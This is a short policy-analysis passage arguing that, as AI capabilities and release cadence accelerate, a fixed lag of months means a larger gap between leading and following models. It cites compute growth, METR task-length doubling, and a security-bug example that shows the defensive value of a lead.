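If capabilities grow faster, a lag of the same number of months means a bigger difference between models. In the two-year example of automated research, the leader's effective compute grew 25-fold a year, so a 55-fold gap in effective compute amounted to a lag of about 15 months. That is only two months more than before, although the gap had more than tripled.

Releases have become more frequent too. SemiAnalysis found that the leading American developers released a new model every 213 days on average before reasoning models, and every 51 days in the current era of AI agents. A seven-month lag used to mean one model behind and now means about four, though each new model may be a smaller improvement.

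METR's measure of how long a task AI can handle shows the same effect. If that length doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader can. If it doubled every three and a half months, the same follower could handle tasks only a quarter as long. IFP uses the seven-month doubling time, but more recent estimates are shorter.

A capability lead matters most when a few months are enough to use it. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. A rival government with a similar model could have used it to find and exploit those bugs. A lead of several months gives defenders time to repair their software first, if the model's developer gives them access and they act on the results.
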